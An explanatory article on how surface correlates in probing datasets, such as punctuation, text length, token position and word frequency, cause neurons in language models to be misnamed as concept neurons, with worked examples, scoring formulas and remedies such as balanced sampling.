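# Confounded concept datasets and misattributed neurons in language models

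## How labelled examples are used to pick out neurons

Large language models process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predict the next token. They learn how to do this during training rather than being programmed to do it, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the models have learned. These researchers often start with a concept, such as the past tense or the French language, and look for the part of the model that represents it. One common method is to collect texts labelled as having or lacking the concept, run them through the model, and pick out the neurons whose activity differs most between the two groups.

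The examples are the weak point, because two groups of texts rarely differ in only one respect. Questions differ from statements in what they do, but also in punctuation, opening words and usually length, and a neuron that tracks any of these will look like a neuron for questions. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and has a neuron that analysts have labelled "lung opacity". If the neuron actually responds to a particular hospital's image markings, the label will mislead clinicians who rely on it.

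### Neurons and their activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and a stack of layers adds to it step by step. Attention layers move information between tokens. The other layers, multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, work on each token separately, and a neuron is one coordinate inside an MLP layer. At a given token, neuron $j$ takes the normalised residual stream $x$, multiplies it by its own weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, which flattens negative sums to about zero and lets positive ones through:

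$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

The result is a single number, the neuron's activation at that token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for the Pythia family of models. The smallest Pythia model has 12,288 neurons, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 524,288.

Llama, Gemma, OLMo and other recent models use a gated version with two sets of input weights. In the variant that Llama and OLMo share, the activation is

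$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

where Swish is another curve that stays near zero for negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that this product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A search that looks only for high activations will therefore miss part of what a gated neuron does.

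Some papers use "neuron" more loosely, for any single dimension of any component, as the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* does (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021). Gurnee and colleagues keep to the MLP layers because the nonlinearity there acts on each coordinate separately, which makes a coordinate more likely to mean something by itself. One could rotate the residual stream and leave the model's computation essentially unchanged, so there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one of its axes. Coordinates outside the MLP layers are better called units, and several of the ranking methods below come from work on units.

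Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are worth studying. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this as a reason to doubt that networks divide naturally into neurons. Much of the field has moved to sparse autoencoders, separate models that rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few active features. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also works at the neuron level,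 searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

A text of twenty tokens gives twenty activations per neuron, and the researcher has to reduce them to one. For a property of a word, such as tense, the natural choice is the activation at that word. For a property of a whole text, the researcher can use the average over all tokens, the maximum, or the value at the last token, as *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) does. Averaging loses information. Gurnee and colleagues note that the average over a French passage cannot distinguish a neuron that fires on all French from one that fires only on French nouns.

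"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports "French neurons", which seem to be specific to French text. The researchers ran European Parliament transcripts in nine languages through language models of different sizes, averaged each neuron's activations over each passage, and looked for neurons that predicted the language. They then fixed the chosen neuron to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. In the smallest model, the error on French text rose by 8% on average, while other languages were almost unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, fixing one neuron to zero raised the error on French by only 0.2%.

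Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish two ways to read a neuron's name or description. On the observational reading, the neuron activates on an input $q$, meaning $a(q) > 0$, if and only if $q$ fits the description. On the causal reading, the model uses the neuron to handle the concept, so giving the neuron the value it takes on a different input changes the output accordingly. They tested 300 of the best-scoring descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. On the observational reading, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.56 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with 1 as perfect). On the causal reading, Huang and colleagues found no evidence for them. GPT-4 had worked from a sample of each neuron's activations rather than from labelled classes, but a name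 based on labelled classes can also be plausible and wrong.

A search through labelled examples shows only that a neuron's activation separated two classes in one collection of texts. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text. They also warn that the parliamentary speeches they used are so alike in style and topic that a probe could have picked up style or topic instead of language.

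### One search, from examples to ranking

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) describes any such reading as a set of inputs (the stimuli) and a rule (the arithmetic) that turns the activations into one statement per neuron. The invented search below has both.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the neurons that represent questions. She takes 500 questions from a quiz collection as positive examples and 500 statements from an encyclopaedia as negative ones. These texts form the probing dataset, and the choice of negatives affects the result as much as the choice of positives. For simplicity, suppose every question has 9 tokens and every statement has 18. Every question, but no statement, ends in a question mark. Four in five questions, and no statements, open with a word like "who" or "when". She records every neuron's activation at every token, averages the activations over each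 text, and scores each neuron by the difference between its average on questions and its average on statements. She then sorts the neurons by score to get a neuron ranking and reports the top $k$, here the top three.

Suppose the model contains these four neurons:

| Neuron | What it responds to | Average, questions | Average, statements | Gap | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
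| A | the question mark (activation 9 there, 0 elsewhere) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | a question word at the start (9 there, 0 elsewhere) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| C | the first token of any text (9 there, 0 elsewhere) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| D | requests for information, however phrased | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

D is the neuron she is looking for. Like real neurons, it is imperfect. It averages 0.5 on nine in ten questions and does not fire on the rest, which are rhetorical. It also averages 0.5 on the one statement in ten that reports somebody's question. It ranks fourth, so the report omits it. C ranks third even though it fires once per text in both classes. Averaging divides that activation by the text's length, which is 9 for a question and 18 for a statement, so the difference in length produces a difference in score.

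If she had read the activations at the last token instead, B and C would have dropped to zero and D would have moved up to second. A would still have ranked first, because the last token of every question is the question mark.

Testing on fresh texts from the same two sources would not reveal the problem either, because A separates those perfectly too. A larger dataset would not help. Yan and colleagues prove bounds on how far a neuron's measured agreement with a concept can stray from its true agreement. If a fixed threshold turns activations into yes or no and accuracy is measured on $n$ examples, the error is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 4 percentage points. Searching half a million neurons at once widens it to about 9, by the same correction that Yan and colleagues apply to a long list of candidate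 concepts. But "true agreement" here means agreement over the population the examples came from. If every question in that population has a question mark, more examples only make the researcher more confident in A.

A question mark is arguably part of being a question, and A is a good neuron for detecting questions in edited prose. The broader name is a mistake because it implies that A will also respond to questions typed without punctuation, such as "what time does the train leave".

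### The scoring rules

The gap in the table is the simplest of the rules in use. Write $a_{ij}$ for the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$, and $P$ and $N$ for the positive and negative examples. The mean-difference score is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}$$

and one usually ranks by its absolute value. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, extend it to concepts with more than two values by summing the absolute differences over all pairs of values. The rule is fast, but it depends on each neuron's scale. Wilam observes that a raw difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens, and so divides by the neuron's ordinary spread.

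Other rules go through a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. With a linear probe each neuron gets a weight $\theta_j$, and the score is $|\theta_j|$. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, who worked on units of older translation and language models, train the probe by minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid a_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |\theta_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

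The first term rewards correct predictions. The $\lambda_1$ term, the L1 penalty, pushes most weights to zero and leaves a short list of neurons. Used alone, it tends to keep one of several neurons that carry the same information and discard the others, which makes the list unstable. The $\lambda_2$ term counteracts this by spreading weight over correlated neurons, and the combination is called elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues set both constants to $10^{-5}$, which lowered accuracy on English parts of speech only slightly, from 94.0% with no penalty to 93.4%.

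Weights are an indirect measure of importance, though. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, object that they shift with the correlations between units, with each unit's variance and with the strength of the penalty. They prefer to choose units by how well a probe performs with them. Their method models the activations for each value $v$ of the concept as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, and obtains the probability of a label by Bayes' rule:

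$$p(v \mid a) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_v, \Sigma_v)\,p(v)}{\sum_{v'} \mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})\,p(v')}$$

The search then goes greedily. Given the set $C$ chosen so far, it adds the unit that most improves the predictions on held-out examples:

$$j^\star = \arg\max_{j \notin C} \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid a_{i,\,C \cup \{j\}}\big)$$

Modelling the activations as Gaussian makes this practical, because the probe for a subset of units can be obtained by deleting the other units' entries from $\mu_v$ and $\Sigma_v$. An ordinary probe would need about 38,400 training runs to pick 50 units out of 768. However, units whose activations don't fit the Gaussian assumption can get the wrong score. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 units out of 768 held most of what the method could extract about a grammatical property.

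Mutual information drops the assumption of a particular shape. It measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(Y; a_j) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid a_j), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

With two equally large classes, the maximum is 1 bit. Only the consistency of the gap matters, not its size. C, the first-token neuron, therefore ties with A in the last column of the table, because its average is always 1.0 on a question and always 0.5 on a statement. D is still last. Average precision, the rule in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, is similar. It ranks the texts by the neuron's activation and measures how close to the top the positive ones are.

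The last rule in common use selects neurons as a set rather than individually. A $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so Gurnee and colleagues train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest absolute weights, retrain on these, and repeat with a smaller $k$ each time. Retraining matters because a neuron's weight changes when other neurons are removed. For small $k$, they also run a slower search whose result can be proven to be the best set.

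In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the choice of rule made little difference. With a single neuron, mean difference reached an average F1 score of 0.832, mutual information 0.831, the L1 probe's weights 0.818 and the provably optimal search 0.831, while a random neuron reached 0.573. Mean difference took 0.3 seconds and the optimal search took 53. The rules agreed partly because they first filtered the neurons by mean difference and passed only the top 1,024 to the other rules (the top 50 to the optimal search). Even without the filter, agreement between rules would be poor evidence against the kind of mistake in the invented search, because all the rules use the same labels on the same texts. A 1-sparse probe on the quiz questions would pick A or C and classify every text correctly.

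Another reason to doubt probe accuracy as a guide to the quality of a neuron ranking is that it also depends on the probe. Antverg and Belinkov paired each probe with rankings from other methods and found cases where a strong probe did better with a deliberately reversed ranking than a weaker probe did with its own best ranking. The strong probes had low selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on randomly assigned labels), which showed that they were partly memorising which label goes with which word.

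### Surface correlates, and two other ways to be wrong

The question mark, the opening word and the length are surface correlates: properties of a text's form that go with the label in the dataset without being the concept. A dataset in which such a property predicts the label is confounded. Six kinds recur in work on language models:

- Token identity: a particular token appears mostly in one class, like the question mark.
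- Frequency: the words in one class are more common in ordinary text than the words in the other.
- Position: the token at which the researcher reads the activation stands earlier in one class.
- Length: the texts in one class are longer.
- Script: the classes use different writing systems, such as Cyrillic and Latin.
- Accompanying words: the concept keeps regular company, as a Python for loop does with the word "range".

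A neuron can also encode the concept faithfully without the model using it. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects correlation and can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Antverg and Belinkov found a gap between probe accuracy and effect on the output in multilingual BERT, an earlier language model. For small sets of units, the Gaussian ranking gave probes their best accuracy. But when they shifted the top-ranked units towards the values typical of the opposite gender in Spanish, 50 units from the mean-difference ranking turned 37% of the model's predictions into the right word with the wrong gender, while the Gaussian ranking took 80 units to reach 25%.

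A neuron may also carry the concept and matter to the model, but only as one of many that would do equally well. Calling it "the" French neuron is then wrong, even if the rest of the claim is right. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons that an L1 probe had linked to false answers and concluded that they are not uniquely localised. An experiment may fail to distinguish an unused neuron from a replaceable one. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation hardly changed the model's answers. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, with these neurons merely responding to it, or that other neurons may have compensated for the loss.

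Surface correlates are the main subject here, partly because the usual remedies for the other two errors do not remove them. Setting neuron A to zero would probably worsen the model's predictions after questions but not after statements, as one would expect of a real question neuron. Repeating the selection on new samples of quiz questions and encyclopaedia sentences would return A every time.

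## Neurons that follow position, length and word frequency

In the invented search for question neurons, two of the wrong candidates responded to particular tokens and one to the first position in a text. Real language models also contain neurons that follow a word's position, fire on a handful of tokens, or vary with how common a word is. If the labels in a probing dataset correlate with one of these quantities, a neuron that follows it is a strong candidate for the top of the ranking. Most of the researchers who found such neurons were not checking published concept neurons, so a particular concept neuron must still be tested directly to show whether it is really a position or frequency neuron.

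### Position and length in translation models

The early evidence comes from translation systems built on LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running state. In 2016, Shi, Knight and Yuret reported units in these systems that track length, and later papers also credit the three researchers with finding units that track word position. The two quantities are closely related because a running count of words gives the position of each word and, at the last word, the length of the sentence.

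Dalvi and colleagues came across position units without using any labels. They trained three translation models on different parts of the same data, with different starting weights, and scored each unit $i$ of a model $m$ by its highest correlation $\rho$ with any unit $j$ of another model $m'$:

$$\text{score}(m,i) = \max_{m' \neq m,\; j}\; \rho(a_{m,i},\, a_{m',j})$$

They expected separately trained models to develop similar units for whatever mattered most to translation. Several of the top units followed the word's position in the sentence. They also trained a probe to tell whether a word was at the beginning, middle or end, and it picked out the same top position units. The probe's top unit was strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end.

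Suppose the activation of such a unit rises evenly from −1 at the first word of a sentence to +1 at the last, and a researcher compares verbs with their subjects. In the nine-word sentence "The committee finally approved the budget after long debate", the activation is −0.75 at the subject (word 2) and −0.25 at the verb (word 4). English verbs usually follow their subjects, so the activation will be higher at the verb in most sentences, and the unit will score well as a verb unit. If the researcher had also counted direct objects as nouns, "budget" (word 6) would have contributed +0.25, and the nouns would have averaged −0.25, the same as the verb.

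Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how closely units follow position. They computed the share of a unit's variance that disappears once the position $p$ is known:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_p\left[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid p)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

They also measured how much of each unit's variance the identity of the token explained. In an English–Spanish model, position explained 92% of the variance of unit 464, and token identity explained 94% of the variance of unit 260. One of their rankings favours units that have a close counterpart in every other model. For eight of the top ten units in that ranking, position explained at least 63% of the variance.

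When Bau and colleagues erased the 50 top-ranked units out of 500, the translations' BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the 50 lowest-ranked units lowered it by 2 or 3 points. Units that merely follow position can rank among the important ones, so a large effect on the output is not evidence that a unit represents a linguistic concept.

A unit can also follow a concept and a surface property at once. Bau and colleagues found a tense unit in an English–Arabic model that was positive on "recognizes" and negative on "published" and "held". Since "held" has no "-ed" ending, spelling alone does not explain the unit's behavior. But the unit also fired weakly on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", apparently because they end in "s" like a present-tense verb.

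### Token detectors and position neurons in transformers

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for both kinds of neuron in OPT, a family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's activation function turns every negative sum into exactly zero, so a neuron is either on or off. They ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopaedia text, mathematics, forum posts and code, and recorded when each neuron was on.

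A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens appeared. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, and smaller models have fewer. These neurons are in the first half of the network. In models below 13 billion parameters, their number rises over the early layers and then falls, while the larger models have many from the first layer.

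Most detectors respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". One neuron in layer 10 of the largest model fires on "he", "him" and "himself". If a researcher compared passages about men with passages about women, this neuron would probably rank high as a neuron for men, although it would not fire when a text mentions a man only by name.

For position, Voita and colleagues used texts that filled the model's whole window of $T = 2048$ tokens. Let $f_p$ be how often a neuron fires at position $p$, and $f$ how often it fires overall. The mutual information between firing and position is

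$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right]$$

They classed a neuron as positional if $I$ exceeded 0.05. This threshold is fairly low. A neuron that fires on 30% of tokens in the first half of the window and 70% in the second half reaches 0.08 (with natural logarithms). But the clearest cases depend almost entirely on position. They are on in certain ranges and off everywhere else, whether the text is an encyclopaedia article, a maths problem or code. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten of these neurons, whose ranges together cover every position in the window.

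In models below 6.7 billion parameters, the most common type of position neuron switches on and off repeatedly along the text, which lets the model determine a token's position quite precisely. Larger models have none of these and use neurons that mark broader ranges of positions. In most model sizes, position neurons are common in the first third of the layers and reappear in later layers, where they follow position less strictly.

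The threshold may also miss neurons that matter for short texts. A neuron that fires at each of the first ten positions and nowhere else has a mutual information of only about 0.03, because it is off for more than 99% of the window. In a probing dataset of single sentences, those ten positions can cover a whole text. Voita and colleagues began studying position because they had noticed neurons that never fired beyond the first few tokens.

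If the researcher reads activations at the last token, differences in length make position neurons look like concept neurons. In the invented quiz dataset, a neuron that is on only from position 12 onwards would be off at the end of every 9-token question and on at the end of every 18-token statement. It would separate the classes perfectly, as the question-mark neuron did, and the researcher might report it as a neuron for statements.

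*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the position test on GPT-2 models and found position neurons concentrated in the first three layers. It focuses mainly on "universal" neurons, the 1–5% that fire on the same inputs as some neuron in each of several separately trained models. The most common type fires on one particular word or part of a word, and most of these neurons are in the first two layers. Others respond to the previous token. One of these fires just after a comma and could be mistaken for a relative-pronoun neuron, because "which" often follows a comma.

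The same search also found neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms throughout the network, so a neuron that ranks highest for verbs may really be a verb neuron.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing all the others, and the effect was largest in the first layer. They did not sort the neurons by type, so it is unclear how much of this effect comes from neurons that follow tokens or positions.

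The counts for OPT and GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models, because both families learn a separate vector for each absolute position, whereas most current models encode the distance between tokens. However, a small model that Voita and colleagues trained without position information still developed position neurons, though not the type that switches on and off repeatedly. Architectural details also matter. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises its activations at a different point from the rest of the family, has position neurons, but its neurons are not tied to small sets of tokens in the same way.

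### Frequency of the word being read

The best evidence that activations follow word frequency comes from units in the residual stream. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied two units in BERT, numbers 308 and 381, whose associated weights are unusually large across successive layers. Disabling both units means disabling only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling two random units made no difference.

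They then ran Wikipedia text through BERT and compared the size of each unit's activation with how common the token was in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher for units 308 and 381 than for random units. It was strongest in the early layers for unit 308 and in the middle layers for unit 381.

A researcher looking for a representation of fame could find a unit that follows word frequency instead. Suppose she compares the names of famous and obscure people, and the tokens in the famous names occur once in 100,000 tokens of training text, while those in the obscure names occur once in 10 million. A unit whose activation rises by 1 with every tenfold increase in frequency will be 2 higher on the famous names, even if the model encodes no information about these people. To separate fame from frequency, she would need famous people with rare names, such as Srinivasa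 Ramanujan, and unknown people with common ones. Rare names also tend to split into more tokens, so the classes may differ in position and length too.

To test whether frequency causes these outlier units, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from scratch. The first used ordinary text with a separator token after every sentence. The second used text with about a tenth as many separators. For the third, they randomly replaced many common tokens in the text with rare ones. The table shows accuracy on the same inference test.

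| Training text | Full model | Without its most damaging outlier unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Fewer separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The small loss in the last row suggests that a skewed frequency distribution helps produce damaging outliers. But the model in that row was also worse to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The middle row is harder to interpret because separators are among the most frequent tokens, yet removing most of them made the outlier more damaging. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model had only one important outlier and relied on it more.

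### Frequency of the word being predicted

Later work on models that generate text links outlier units to the frequency of the next word rather than the current one. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found between 4 and 38 outlier units in each. Setting Pythia-12b's 36 outliers to zero lowered its next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of distinct tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only the outliers, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. In BERT, by contrast, removing outliers led to more predictions of common words. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the conflict. Three of the eight models, OPT-13b, Gemma-9b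 and Stable-12b, also deviated from the main pattern in various ways.

These units can confound a dataset when the texts in one class tend to stop just before a common word. For example, the next word after "of" is often "the", while the next word after "Professor" is usually a name, which is less common.

Some MLP neurons also adjust predictions by word frequency. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, call them token frequency neurons. A model that ignored context would do best to predict each token $i$ with its overall frequency $p_i$ in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410m's predictions come closer to these frequencies when the model is less certain. They turned the frequencies into a direction $v$ in the space of output scores:

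$$v_i = \log p_i - \text{mean}(\log p)$$

Moving the scores along $v$ makes common tokens more likely and rare tokens less likely. To find the neurons that work this way, they fixed each final-layer neuron to its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They called this the total effect, TE. They then restored the frequency part of the scores. If $l$ are the original scores and $l'$ the scores after the ablation, the corrected scores are

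$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l')\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

The remaining change in error is the direct effect, DE. The share of the neuron's effect that passes through word frequency is $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, which reached about 0.6 for some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1b.

This test identifies neurons by what they write to the output, whereas a concept search identifies them by what makes them fire. A token frequency neuron doesn't necessarily fire on common words or rare ones. When Stolfo and colleagues fed Pythia-410m a 100-token passage twice in a row, four of the six neurons they examined became much more active during the repetition. Because choruses repeat, a comparison of song lyrics with news reports could therefore mislabel one of these neurons as a lyrics neuron.

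In 2025, several papers extended this work to rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) studies how neurons in the final MLP layer come to specialise in them during training. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that GPT-2 XL and Pythia models need neurons for rare tokens beyond those that suffice for common ones. These neurons are scattered rather than grouped, and *Distributed Specialization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. A researcher therefore cannot avoid frequency effects by leaving one block of neurons out of the search.

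## How a surface correlate changes the ranking, in calculation and in experiments

Position neurons and token detectors do not harm a concept search if the property they respond to is equally common in both classes. When the property is more common in one class, such a neuron can outrank the concept neuron. Whether it does depends on how uneven the property is across the classes and how strongly each neuron responds.

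### The mean-difference ranking

Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons that represent politeness, and she has 500 polite requests and 500 rude ones. The surface correlate is the word "please", which appears in 90% of the polite requests and in 10% of the rude ones, such as "please stop wasting my time". The model contains a concept neuron whose activation is 1 higher on polite requests than on rude ones, with or without "please". It also contains a surface neuron whose activation is 2 higher on requests with "please" than on those without it, polite or rude.

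Let $p$ be the share of positive examples with the correlate and $q$ the share of negative examples with it. If a surface neuron's activation is $b$ without the correlate and $b + s$ with it, its mean-difference score is

$$(b + sp) - (b + sq) = s(p - q)$$

The surface neuron scores 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 here and the concept neuron scores 1.0, so the surface neuron ranks first. The two neurons would tie at $p - q = 0.5$, for example if "please" appeared in 75% of the polite requests and 25% of the rude ones. When $p = q$, the surface neuron scores zero, however strongly it responds.

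A neuron that responds more strongly to "please" ties with the concept neuron at a smaller $p - q$. With $s = 10$, the tie occurs at $p - q = 0.1$, for example when $p$ is 55% and $q$ is 45%. A large model may also have several neurons that respond to "please", and each could rank above the concept neuron. Reporting the top ten neurons instead of the top one is therefore only a partial safeguard.

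### What a joint probe can correct

The mean-difference rule scores each neuron separately. A probe trained on both neurons can do better, because it can give a neuron less weight if the other one already predicts the label. The linear discriminant, a standard linear probe, shows when this works. Suppose both activations also vary at random, independently of each other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each neuron's weight is then its gap between the classes divided by its variance within a class:

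$$w_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{surface}} = \frac{1.6}{\sigma^2 + 0.36}$$

The extra 0.36 comes from variation in "please" within each class. One polite request in ten lacks the word, which adds 2² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 to the surface neuron's variance within the polite class. The added variance is the same within the rude class. The table gives the weights at three noise levels and each neuron's accuracy when a probe uses it alone.

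| Noise $\sigma$ | Weight, concept neuron | Weight, surface neuron | Accuracy, concept neuron alone | Accuracy, surface neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 84% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 3.6 | 95% | 90% |

The joint probe ranks the concept neuron first only when the noise is below about 0.77. The correction depends on the 50 polite requests without "please" and the 50 rude requests with it, because only these examples in the dataset separate politeness from the word. A clean concept neuron classifies most of them correctly, but a noisy one classifies them so badly that shifting weight to it improves the probe little.

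If every polite request and no rude one contained "please", there would be no exceptions to learn from. The 0.36 would drop to zero, and the surface neuron's weight would be $2/\sigma^2$, twice the concept neuron's at every noise level.

A 1-sparse probe cannot make this correction because it uses only one neuron, whichever is more accurate alone. At a noise of 0.5, it still picks the surface neuron, although the joint probe already ranks the concept neuron first. It switches only when the noise falls to about 0.4, where the concept neuron becomes the better classifier. Dividing by the spread doesn't solve the problem either. Gurnee and colleagues include a rule of this kind, the F-statistic, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. At a noise of 0.5, it would score the surface neuron about 5% higher than the concept neuron.

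A probe can rank neurons correctly and still be a poor measure of politeness. At a noise of 0.5, a change from rude to polite raises the joint probe's output by 4.0, but adding "please" raises it by 2 × 2.6, or 5.2. The surface neuron has the larger effect, despite its smaller weight, because its range is larger. An experiment on a probe's output can therefore reveal a problem even when the neuron ranking is correct.

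A probe can give weight to a surface neuron even when the concept neuron is noiseless. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for max-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose the concept neuron is exactly +1 on polite requests and −1 on rude ones, while the surface neuron is exactly +2 and −2. The concept neuron alone classifies everything correctly, with a margin of 1. A weighted sum that gives the surface neuron twice the weight of the concept neuron has a margin of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, so training produces that sum. The proof holds even if the correlate predicts the label only for the examples nearest the boundary.

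### Balanced sampling

The most direct remedy is to make $p$ and $q$ equal. The researcher first counts her texts in each combination of label and correlate, called a cell:

| | With "please" | Without "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 450 | 50 |
| Rude | 50 | 450 |

She can then balance the dataset in three ways. One is matching, where she pairs each polite request with a rude one so that both contain "please" or both lack it, and discards any text left without a partner. This gives 50 pairs with the word and 50 without, so she keeps 200 of her 1,000 texts.

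Stratifying keeps every text. She computes the gap separately for requests with and without "please", then averages the two gaps. In both groups, the surface neuron's gap is 0 and the concept neuron's is 1.

Reweighting gives each text with label $y$ and correlate value $c$ the weight

$$\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)}$$

A polite request with "please" gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and one without it gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. Reweighting and stratifying produce the same scores in this example, but the weights can also be used when training a probe.

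Because the 100 exceptions carry half of the total weight, the 1,000 texts give estimates of the gaps that are only about as precise as those from 360 equally weighted texts. *When More is Less* (2023) illustrates how discarding data can hurt image classifiers trained on chest X-rays from different hospitals, where the hospital was correlated with the disease. Balancing the disease rates often helped but sometimes failed, and it helped more consistently in comparisons that used the same amount of data.

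Labelling errors also do the most damage among the exceptions. If annotators wrongly marked 2% of the 450 polite requests with "please" as rude, nine texts would join the 50 that belong in the cell for rude requests with "please". They would make up 15% of that cell, and reweighting would amplify their effect.

None of the three methods works if a cell is empty, so the researcher has to find or write the missing texts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The usual training data compare benchmark questions with ordinary chat, which confounds a prompt's purpose with its format. To cross the two, the study used a language model to rewrite real chat queries as rigid test items, and took the opening turns of a dialogue dataset as tests in a casual format. Rewriting can introduce a new correlate, though,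 because only one of the four cells then has the rewriting model's style. Minimal pairs control for more than crossing does, because they also hold the rest of the text fixed.

Balancing also becomes harder with each additional correlate. Combined with the concept label, one yes-or-no correlate gives four cells and six give 128, which leaves an average of fewer than eight texts per cell in a dataset of 1,000. Position, length and frequency are not yes-or-no properties, so they need more divisions. Wilam's study of Python constructs uses four token classes and five position bands, which make 20 cells before any split by concept.

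Researchers can still balance several properties approximately. *Fresh in memory* (2025) examines probes that identify the stage of training in which a model learned something. The probes might have been detecting simple differences in the model's output scores, so the study balanced seven statistics of those scores at once. Balancing removes examples, which itself weakens a probe, so the study compared the result with a probe trained after random removal. Balancing weakened the probes more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions, which suggests that these seven statistics explain little of what the probes detect.

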